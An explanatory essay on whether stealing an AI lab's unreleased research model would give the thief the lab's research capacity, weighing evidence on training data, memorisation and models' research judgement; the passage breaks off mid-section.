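# Is an AI lab's internal research model a portable copy of the lab's research capacity?

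## What does it mean to call a model a copy of a lab's research capacity?

AI labs now use their own models to do much of the research that leads to the next ones. An internal research model is one that a lab uses for its own AI research and has not released. People who write about AI security disagree over what a thief would gain by stealing one. Some hold that the model contains the lab's accumulated know-how, so whoever steals it also gets the lab's research capacity, meaning the rate at which an organisation can produce better AI systems with all the resources it has. Others hold that a lab's lead depends on computing power, infrastructure, data and organisation, which stealing a model would not transfer. The disagreement matters in practice because strong protection is expensive and slows research.

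A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who copies those files and has suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

Several companies use internal research models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in its *Progress Report* (2026) how it gained access between March and June 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic has published the most detail about what these models do. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the making of a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). By May 2026, Claude,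 Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag at fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that this would normally have taken two to three days of work.

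In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing regular measures of its AI development, starting with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). About 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously. "Leads" is a grade on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and means that the AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise, as 杨宸 explained in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* (2026) for a Chinese business outlet. None of these figures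 separates released models from unreleased ones, though Anthropic's charts show staff using one model, Claude Mythos Preview, before its release.

### What a thief can copy

A lab's assets can be sorted into three groups. The first is the model weights. The second is everything else stored as files: the lab's source code, training data, logs of past experiments, and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and lets it work as an agent. Chips, electricity, staff and working routines make up the third group, which nobody can copy. A recipient (whoever holds the model after a theft or leak) can get the weights in a single theft, but may need further thefts to get the code and logs, which are stored in many places. The recipient has to buy, build or hire the chips, power and people.

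Staff have much tacit knowledge, which is know-how they have not written down and sometimes cannot. An engineer who senses in the first hours of a training run that it will fail may be unable to explain how they know. This is partly why labs, like other organisations, do not make copies of themselves. The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom Dwarkesh Patel quotes in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), asked why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. He answered that corporations are made up of people, who cannot easily be copied.

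This sorting works only while each asset stays in its group, and training can move assets between groups. If a lab trains a model on its code, documents and experiment records, some of what was in those files, and perhaps some of what the people who wrote them knew, may end up in the weights.

### RAND's contrast between weights and insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes a stolen model from stolen know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include new architectures, ways of cleaning data at scale, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running a finished model well, including harnesses. The definition excludes computing power, raw datasets, finished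 models and anything already public. The same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as something its developers could explain in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish sharply between the value of stolen weights and the value of stolen insights. A thief with the weights of a leading model can immediately run it, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. Stolen insights instead provide the capacity to build models, and the thief can apply them to one generation after another. The RAND team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before publication would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

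The value of stolen insights varies a great deal from thief to thief, because carrying out a stolen recipe takes enough computing power, data and engineering talent. A thief without these can still sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to fill one particular gap.

An internal research model does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. If the lab trained it on internal documents, the file contains insights, so stealing the weights also means stealing know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list model weights among the places where an insight can be stored, and they note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. If the lab kept its documents out of training but the model is good enough at research to find new techniques, the immediate capability the thief gains is the ability to produce insights. The stolen file partly supplies talent,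 one of RAND's conditions, but not computing power or data.

This matters for protection because RAND allows that a lab might reasonably guard its weights much more strictly than its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. That choice assumes the lab can distinguish its weights from its insights.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The model is a copy of the lab's research capacity" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

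| Claim | What it asserts | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge claim | The weights contain what the lab knows, such as its recipes and results | Cut off from the lab's files, the model gives unpublished details that match the lab's records, and a similar model without internal training data gets them wrong | The model gives only published facts and plausible guesses |
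| Skill claim | The model can do research work as the lab's own staff would, including choosing what to try | Away from the lab's staff, the model picks and completes experiments on open problems about as successfully as they do | The model carries out set tasks well but depends on someone able to choose them |
| Capacity claim | The model would give another holder the lab's rate of progress | An organisation that obtains the model, and nothing else from the lab, starts to improve its systems at close to the lab's pace | Its pace barely changes, or stays tied to the computing power it already had |

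The knowledge claim can be true while the skill claim is false. A model might be a very good archive of last year's training settings and failed ideas, yet be unable to judge which experiment should get next week's chips. The skill claim can also be true while the capacity claim is false. An organisation with only a few hundred chips could have a model that works as well as the lab's best researchers and still be unable to run the excellent experiments the model proposes. Nor does the skill claim depend on the knowledge claim, since a model could be a first-rate researcher without having seen any of the lab's internal writing, as a talented newcomer can be.

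Results so far on the skill claim depend heavily on how the test is designed. Models do extremely well when the goal is fixed in advance. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

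Choosing what to try is harder to measure. It requires research judgement, often called research taste, which is the ability to tell in advance which ideas and experiments are likely to work. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The judge preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved on, the 64% does not show that the model has better judgement than the staff. The improvement between the two models is more informative. Even so, a staff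 member had already chosen a problem worth working on and begun the investigation, and a recipient of the model would have to do that themselves.

Models have done less well in tests outside the labs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This is the kind of result that counts against the skill claim, because the models were working for an organisation other than their developer. But it is weak evidence about internal research models in particular, because Epoch AI studies AI rather than building frontier systems.

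The capacity claim has no comparable test, because no lab will give its best unreleased model to a rival to see how fast the rival improves. We have to rely on evidence about parts of the claim, such as how far research depends on computing power and what happened when others obtained some of a lab's assets.

### Who holds the two views

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was the best-known advocate of the idea that know-how matters more than hardware. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* warned of Chinese espionage against American labs. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold a year, which compounds to about tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. The leading labs had stopped publishing, so these gains would stay private unless someone stole them. He concluded that within a few years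 the secrets would matter more than a cluster of chips ten or a hundred times larger.

Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not do much for China without the recipe behind it. The theft that worried him most was of a model that could itself do AI research, because China could use it at once to automate its own research, even from far behind, and eliminate any American lead. This is the strongest form of the claim that a model is a copy of a lab's research capacity. It assumes that the thief is not short of chips. *Situational Awareness* says elsewhere that China might well outbuild the United States in power and data centres.

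His arithmetic has also become less certain. The threefold annual rate has support, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a similar figure. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of this progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. If so, a recipe is less useful to a recipient who cannot train at that scale.

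In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee argues that a thief would learn a model's architecture from its weights but not much else about how to do AI research, unless the model had been trained on secrets such as OpenAI's internal documents. A commenter doubted that current models' training data includes such material. Banerjee still considers an unreleased model well worth stealing if it speeds up research. He imagines an internal GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times faster and would do the same for a thief who ran it. He says this would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog ahead.

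But how much a multiplier adds depends on the research capacity it multiplies. Suppose that in a year the lab would make ten units of progress without the model and the thief would make one, and that the model multiplies both by five. Before the theft, the lab makes fifty units to the thief's one. Afterward the thief makes five, which puts it ahead of every rival of its own size but still at a tenth of the lab's speed. So Banerjee's example supports the view that the model is valuable, but not the capacity claim. It may also overstate the thief's gain, since the thief would need enough chips to run the model at the lab's scale.

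Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, makes the boldest case that a copied model takes tacit knowledge with it. He imagines Google with a million AI engineers, equivalents of its most celebrated programmers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". He argues that AI firms will be able to clone their culture and institutional knowledge, which human firms cannot do. But he was writing about future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and he gave a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He was also describing a firm that copies its own workers, with its own data and systems around them. A thief may not have all of that data and those systems, so the argument is weaker for a stolen model. His other point still applies to theft. Once labour is easy to copy, a firm's advantage shifts to its intellectual property, which a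 competitor cannot get by poaching staff but might get by stealing it. In his account, computing power becomes the limiting factor once talent can be copied.

The opposing view has clear support from Anthropic, which wrote in 2026 that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how fast a lab can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how soon it has the results. It added that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. But this supports the resources view less than it first appears to, because Claude is itself one of the tools. Anthropic was arguing that AI could speed up research greatly even without good research taste.

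Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that most of the computing power AI labs pay for is experiment compute, which is used to try out ideas. This is partly because labs have to run an algorithm at scale to find out whether it works at scale. A thief who has the weights still has to pay for experiment compute.

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to measure how much private technique matters. As MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes, they analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, separating the effects of computing power, progress shared across the field and advantages specific to one company. Their paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), finds that company-specific advantages are real but show up less at the frontier than in smaller, cheaper models. Among major developers, the computing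 power needed to reach a modest score on a broad knowledge test fell by a factor of 50, and private and shared techniques contributed equally to such gains. These findings complicate both sides' arguments, because private know-how seems to help a recipient who is short of chips and would accept a less capable model more than one who wants to lead the field.

Labs behave as if their knowledge would be useful to other labs. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers already have chips, data and engineers, so on RAND's account they would gain the most from a stolen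 insight.

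## How much of a lab's own work ends up in its models' weights?

A model can contain a lab's recipes only if its training exposed it to them, so the knowledge claim depends first on what labs put into their training data. Labs publish little about this. The clearest evidence is about material that OpenAI leaves out of that data.

### OpenAI's held-out codebase

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released internal measurements of how well the company's base models predict text. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe the test material as a fixed dataset from OpenAI's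 own codebase. The dataset is "held out", meaning OpenAI does not train on it and can use it as a fair test.

The score is the model's log-perplexity, also called its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The score is the average loss over all the tokens, and lower is better. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and the much older GPT-4o about 0.904. These scores mean that the newer model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 47% (as a geometric mean), against 40% for the older one.

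A strong model can guess much of a lab's private code without having seen it, because most of any program is routine: closing brackets, repeated variable names, standard ways of opening a file. Its average accuracy on code reveals little about whether it can predict the few tokens that would contain a secret, such as an unusual setting in a training script. A model that produces something close to a lab's internal code may simply be guessing well, so a test of whether it learned that code in training needs a comparison model with no internal training data.

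OpenAI's staff had explained their choice of test in a 2025 talk about GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the talk, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase, "which we know is not out there", the company's best held-out test. The staff joked that a model is its monorepo loss (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a recap by Weights & Biases, which sells AI development tools, adds that OpenAI deliberately excluded such datasets from training.

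How much of the codebase this covers is less clear. The remark in the talk establishes only that the code is not public, which rules out collecting it from the web by accident. The recap goes further, but it is second-hand. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the dataset behind the 2026 figures is a small sample. A lab could hold out a sample and train on everything else, but a company's code is full of near-copies, so training on neighbouring files would improve the score for the wrong reason. OpenAI's staff warned in the talk that if the test data resembles the training data, a change that helps a model memorise will look like a change that makes it smarter. OpenAI therefore probably keeps most of its codebase out of pretraining, though nobody has published proof.

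Even if it does, this tells us only about pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) stresses that the loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. OpenAI could measure a base model one day and start training a copy of it on the entire codebase the next, and the published score would be the same. The chart includes an unreleased model from November 2026, which scored 0.732. OpenAI apparently tested that model's base version on unseen code, but the chart cannot show what the company trained it on afterwards.

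A test on code also doesn't show whether design documents, experiment logs and internal chat end up in the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* lists the model's training data as a mix of publicly available data, data from partners and custom datasets developed in-house. The in-house datasets might be anything from exercises written by contractors to records of staff at work. The system card also mentions techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones. Internal knowledge that an earlier model absorbed can reach a later one indirectly this way.

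Anthropic appears to use the same kind of test. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), an article that Claude wrote for a Japanese news site, reports that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values. Consistent with this, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's figure, although the two models are close on Anthropic's index of general capability. The difference must come mostly from the test text or the way of counting.

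### Developers that train on their own work

Other companies have put their own work into models on purpose. Business Insider reported in February 2024 that Google had built Goose, a coding model for its employees. According to an internal document, Goose was trained on 25 years of the company's engineering expertise. It could answer questions about Google's technology and write code for its internal systems. Petros Maniatis and Daniel Tarlow of Google had already described a related system, DIDACT, in *Large sequence models for software development activities* (2023). DIDACT learned from how engineers worked as well as from their finished code. It was trained on successive edits, failed builds, reviewers' comments and the fixes that followed.

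Meta has extended this to its employees' everyday computer work. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Meta wanted the data to train agents that can use a computer as office workers do.

These cases show that frontier developers regard their own staff's work as training data. They are weaker evidence that the weights contain anything worth stealing. Most of the material is ordinary software and office work. A model's knowledge of Google's build system, while useful to Google's engineers, would be nearly useless to a thief who uses a different one. The recipe for training the next Gemini would be far more valuable, but the public accounts do not establish that Goose was trained on it.

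Goose is also informative because Google made it for staff only. A lab has a strong commercial reason to keep confidential documents out of any model it sells, because the model might repeat them to customers. That reason largely disappears for a model that only employees use. A lab could keep its codebase out of the base model, then test and sell one version and train another on internal material for its researchers. Evidence about released models is therefore a poor guide to internal research models, and probably understates how much of the lab's work they contain.

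### Four routes from a lab's files to a model's answers

Pretraining is the broadest route for a lab's work into a model's weights. Developers break text into tokens, the model predicts each token from those before it, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. If a lab adds its own code and documents to the training data, they go through the same process, but they would be a tiny part of the total. For example, if a lab had a billion tokens of internal material and trained on 20 trillion tokens in all, its own work would make up 0.005% of the data. The lab could increase that material's influence by repeating it or concentrating it near the end of the run.

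Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. A lab might use questions and answers about its own tools, or records of staff solving problems. The prediction task can stay the same, but internal material now makes up a large share of the training data at this stage. A lab can also fine-tune a copy and leave the original unchanged, so fine-tuning is the natural way to build an in-house expert model.

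In reinforcement learning, the lab sets a task, the model attempts it many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. A lab could turn a bug that once broke its training code into such a task, with an automatic check for whether the fix works. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models attempt tasks like this. We can't tell from that number alone how many come from the company's own research.

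Reinforcement learning is better at teaching skills than facts. Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, point out in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) that it conveys a roughly fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of the attempt's length. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so conveying a page of text through scores alone would take thousands of attempts. A model can still pick up internal names and conventions that it sees and uses repeatedly in successful attempts, but it mainly learns to work in ways that the lab's graders reward.

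Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. When someone asks a question, the harness searches the lab's files and copies relevant passages into the model's input, which the model uses to answer. The next conversation starts without those passages. Anthropic's debugging example in the previous section worked largely this way, with an engineer supplying text and access to the computing cluster. An answer based on retrieval may be more accurate and up to date than anything in the weights, since staff can correct a document and get the corrected answer the same day.

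A lab's own researchers may not notice whether their model learned an answer in training or looked it up in the lab's files. For example, a model that can explain why an experiment failed in March may have found the write-up seconds earlier. Someone who receives only the weights loses whatever the model had to look up. A test of whether the knowledge is in the weights therefore has to cut the model off from the lab's files.

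Internal documents that an agent only looks up can also end up in a later model's training data. The record of the agent's session contains the passages it found, so if the lab trains a new model on records of successful sessions, it trains on those passages too, even though nobody decided to train on the document. A lab that wants to keep a secret out of its weights has to check its agents' session records as well as its document store.

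### Would a lab's secrets fit?

John Morris, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training hundreds of models on random strings of bits. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. As the team enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, a parameter being one of the numbers that make up the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters the sum is

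1,000,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 450 gigabytes.

The estimate extrapolates a long way. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, several hundred times fewer than a trillion, and documents are not random strings. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies to measure something closer to factual knowledge. They found about 2 bits per parameter, which would give 250 gigabytes for a trillion parameters. Under either estimate, the model also needs that capacity for everything else it learns, including languages, programming and the contents of much of the web.

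Still, a lab's most valuable secrets may take up very little space. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about how AI might develop, Dean (2025) treats a month's most valuable insights as 10 kilobytes of text or code, or roughly four pages. He counts a lab's secrets as secure only if no more than a tenth of this, 1 kilobyte, leaks. He assumes the model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or a trillion parameters at two bytes each. He describes the secrets as about a million times easier to move than the weights, but his figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes differ by a factor of two billion.

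At 10 kilobytes a month, ten years of top insights would come to 1.2 megabytes, or less than three millionths of 450 gigabytes. Dean chose 10 kilobytes as a definition for forecasting and did not measure it, and those four pages would help only a reader who already knew how to build a frontier model. But even if the monthly figure were much larger, the insights would still be a tiny fraction of the 450 gigabytes.

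OpenAI's scores give a rough estimate of how much of a model's capacity an entire codebase would take up. Pachocki notes that a predictor is equivalent to a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the less extra information it needs to reconstruct it. A score of 0.761 is about 1.1 bits per token. If a lab had a billion tokens of code as predictable as OpenAI's sample, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would need to store about 1.1 billion additional bits, or 137 megabytes, to reproduce the code exactly. That is 0.03% of the model's estimated capacity. Even if the true capacity were a tenth of the estimate, the code would take up only about 0.3% of it.

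### Why repetition matters more than space

Each time a model trains on a text, its weights change slightly, and later training on other texts partly undoes the change. A passage that appears once among trillions of tokens usually has only a small lasting effect on the weights. Repetition strengthens that effect, and seeing the same fact worded in different ways helps the model connect it with different questions.

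Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit after 100 times. When they mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures. Labelling the useful texts with their source reversed much of this loss. Internal documents in a pretraining mix are in a similar position, since nearly all the other text is about something else.

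An insight that is small enough to steal easily is therefore also one that a model can easily fail to learn in training. A technique that a lab adopts will appear in the design document, the code, the reviews, the staff's questions and every later experiment that uses it, while an idea that failed after two days may appear in only one log. Unless the lab makes a special effort, the weights are more likely to contain established methods than abandoned ones, and last year's methods than last month's. But Dean's measure of value counts only the most recent month, which the weights are less likely to cover.

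Lu and colleagues tried to teach a model their own company's documents so it could serve as an internal assistant that still followed instructions well. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested each version on questions about the documents and on IF-eval, a standard test of following instructions.

| Version of the model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
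|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% general conversation | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixed version after a further repair stage | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone more than doubled the model's score on them but ruined it as an assistant. Mixing in ordinary conversation limited the damage, but the model learned less from the documents. In the repair stage, the model trained on the mixture wrote answers to general prompts, and the original model graded them token by token. This restored almost all of the lost ability without erasing the new knowledge.

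A company can put its documents into a model's weights cheaply and keep the model usable. But the best version still got most of the questions wrong, even though it had been deliberately trained on the material. Some answers were also guessable, since the model scored 18% at the start. The model was far smaller than a frontier model, and larger models generally retain more from each exposure, so an internal research model would probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

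Research on small collections suggests that a model learns their contents best from many varied rewrites. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues, 2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about 265 books and articles, which totalled 1.3 million tokens. The model could not look anything up. Training it on the original texts lowered its accuracy slightly from about 39%. A stronger model then picked out the people, places and ideas in each text and wrote many new passages about how they were connected. Training the smaller model on several hundred million tokens of these passages raised its accuracy to about 56%.

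The original model, not trained on the rewritten material but able to retrieve passages from the texts, scored about 60%. Training on the rewritten material thus gave roughly 80% of the benefit of access to the documents. A thief who took the trained model would get most of that benefit without stealing the documents themselves.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta had a model devise its own ways of studying a text and generate its own practice material. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, about four times as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. It answered only 26% of questions about companies' financial filings, but that was still more than double the result of ordinary fine-tuning. Filings are closer to a lab's internal records than encyclopedia articles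 are, with many similar figures that differ from year to year.

These experiments suggest that how much of a lab's work ends up in the weights depends mainly on whether the lab intends to put it there. Few details are likely to survive if the lab simply adds its documents to a huge pretraining mix, but a large share can survive if it pays for a model to rewrite them hundreds of times. This is inexpensive by a frontier lab's standards, but a lab with good retrieval may see little reason to do it, since its staff get better answers from the documents themselves.

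### What the records leave out

Rewriting cannot add tacit knowledge that nobody recorded. If a researcher changes a setting because a curve looked wrong, the log records the new setting but not the reason. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading lab have broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Some of what they remember will never have been written down. The next section, on research judgement, considers whether a model can recover part of the missing reasoning by studying which experiments worked.

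The unrecorded share is probably shrinking. DIDACT's training data and Meta's monitoring software both capture steps people take that used to go unrecorded. Agents also leave records, because each command they run and message they write passes through software that can save it. As agents take over more of the experiments at a lab like Anthropic, more of the research process becomes available for training. The conversations in which people decide what the agents should work on may still go unrecorded.

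A model may also hold a fact that it cannot state when asked. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge, but that access is not automatic. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies until they could recite them. Models that had seen only one version of each biography almost always failed to answer direct questions, such as where a person was born, even after practice with similar questions about other people. Models that had seen several versions, with the wording and order changed, answered well over 90% correctly.

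Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on the direction of the question. *The Reversal Curse* (Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but when given a parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. Similarly, a research model might recall a training run's learning rate when given the run's name, but fail to name the run when given the learning rate. Someone who has never worked at the lab would not know the run's name, so they could not ask the first question.

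Unreliable recall is a much bigger handicap outside the lab than inside it. If a model answers 41% of questions about a company's documents correctly, the other 59% can look just as convincing. An employee who doubts a setting the model gives can check it in the company's files, while someone outside who has only the model has to run the experiment.

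## Can a model learn a lab's research judgement?

A stolen recipe improves one part of a model, but research judgement helps with every experiment the recipient runs afterwards, including experiments on techniques nobody had thought of at the time of the theft. *My Research Process*, an essay on how to do AI research, argues that this judgement, including the sense of which odd results to follow up, is largely learned. If people learn it from experience, a model might too, provided someone has recorded the experience.

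Good judgement helps a lab mainly by avoiding experiments that would fail. Suppose a lab can run 100 experiments a month and one idea in twenty works, so it finds five improvements. If it could discard half of the bad ideas before testing them, and had enough ideas to keep running 100 experiments, it would find nearly ten improvements with the same chips. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in models, quotes a warning from the AI 2027 scenario that without such judgement, automated research would hit "sharply diminishing returns" because of hardware limits.

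### Learning from which ideas worked

Published papers mostly report ideas that succeeded. A lab's own records also include promising ideas that failed after a week of computing. Each entry pairs an idea with its outcome, and a model needs such pairs to learn to predict results. In the simplest version, the model is given a research goal and two competing ideas, and learns to predict which is likely to work better.

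Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tried this with published research. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and let it search older papers for related work. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted only consistent answers as correct. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%.

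On 45 pairs from language-processing research, the majority vote of five human experts was right on 22 (48.9%), no better than chance. The fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain.

These results partly answer whether a model can recover reasoning that staff never wrote down. Wen and colleagues reached 77% accuracy by training a model only on which idea won, but only 48% when they trained it on explanations it had written itself. A model can therefore learn to choose better from a log that records what a researcher changed and what happened, but not why, though it may not be able to explain its choices. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that give reasons. One version reached 71% accuracy, but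 its reasons often shrank to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

A lab's records also lack the results of experiments it chose not to run, and training can't supply them. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, published by an investor, points out that when a lab considers five experiments and runs one, it learns only that one's result. A model trained on such records can learn to imitate the lab's taste without any evidence that the taste was good. It can also mistake the lab's own constraints for general lessons. If a lab never tried a method because its chips handled it badly, the model may learn to avoid that method even on chips that handle it well.

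### How well do models choose without a lab's records?

Any strong model has some research judgement from its general training. If the recipient of a stolen model can already buy or download another strong model, they gain only the stolen model's advantage in judgement over that one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this general ability on eight new AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, kept the same across runs, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

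The paper defines experimental taste as a multiplier on computing power. A researcher who reaches the expert's score in half the computing time has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5, a released model, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, an unreleased model three months ahead of the public ones would have about twice their experimental taste, even if it had never seen its lab's internal documents.

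The tasks were easier than real research because the model could check its score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not faced the harder version. The models also accounted poorly for random variation. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement was real. None of the model submissions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human ones.

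A modest model that anyone can download can also save a lot of computing time by choosing which solutions to run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, Qwen3.6-27B, to choose which of 15 candidate solutions an AI research agent should run next. Over 20 tasks, the agent reached its usual 24-hour score in about 15 hours. Its final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when Qwen could run short pilot experiments before choosing. Always picking the candidate that did best in validation would have given 0.748.

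Pilot experiments can also make up for weak judgement. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of past solutions, leading models picked the better solution about two-thirds of the time by reasoning alone. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 79%, and four hours to 84%. A recipient with spare chips could therefore use pilot experiments to replace some of the judgement a more experienced model would provide.

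Models seem weaker at deciding which questions deserve study. *rTaste* (2026) gives agents a new paper and has them propose five small experiments. Other language models judged that about three in five proposals from the larger models met *rTaste*'s standard, compared with about one in five from the smaller models. Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of several AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They estimate that such researchers are right 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. However, their test measures agreement with experts, and the study by Wen and colleagues shows that specialists' opinions can be a poor guide to results.

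### What a private record adds

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the value of a record of experiments. The Amazon-led team collected 2,653 experiments from nine research set-ups, totalling 171,862 hours of H100 time. Most of the set-ups trained small language models from scratch, while others improved a finished model's maths or coding, or made it run faster. Claude Opus 5 read each proposed change, sometimes along with records of past experiments, and predicted how much the change would help.

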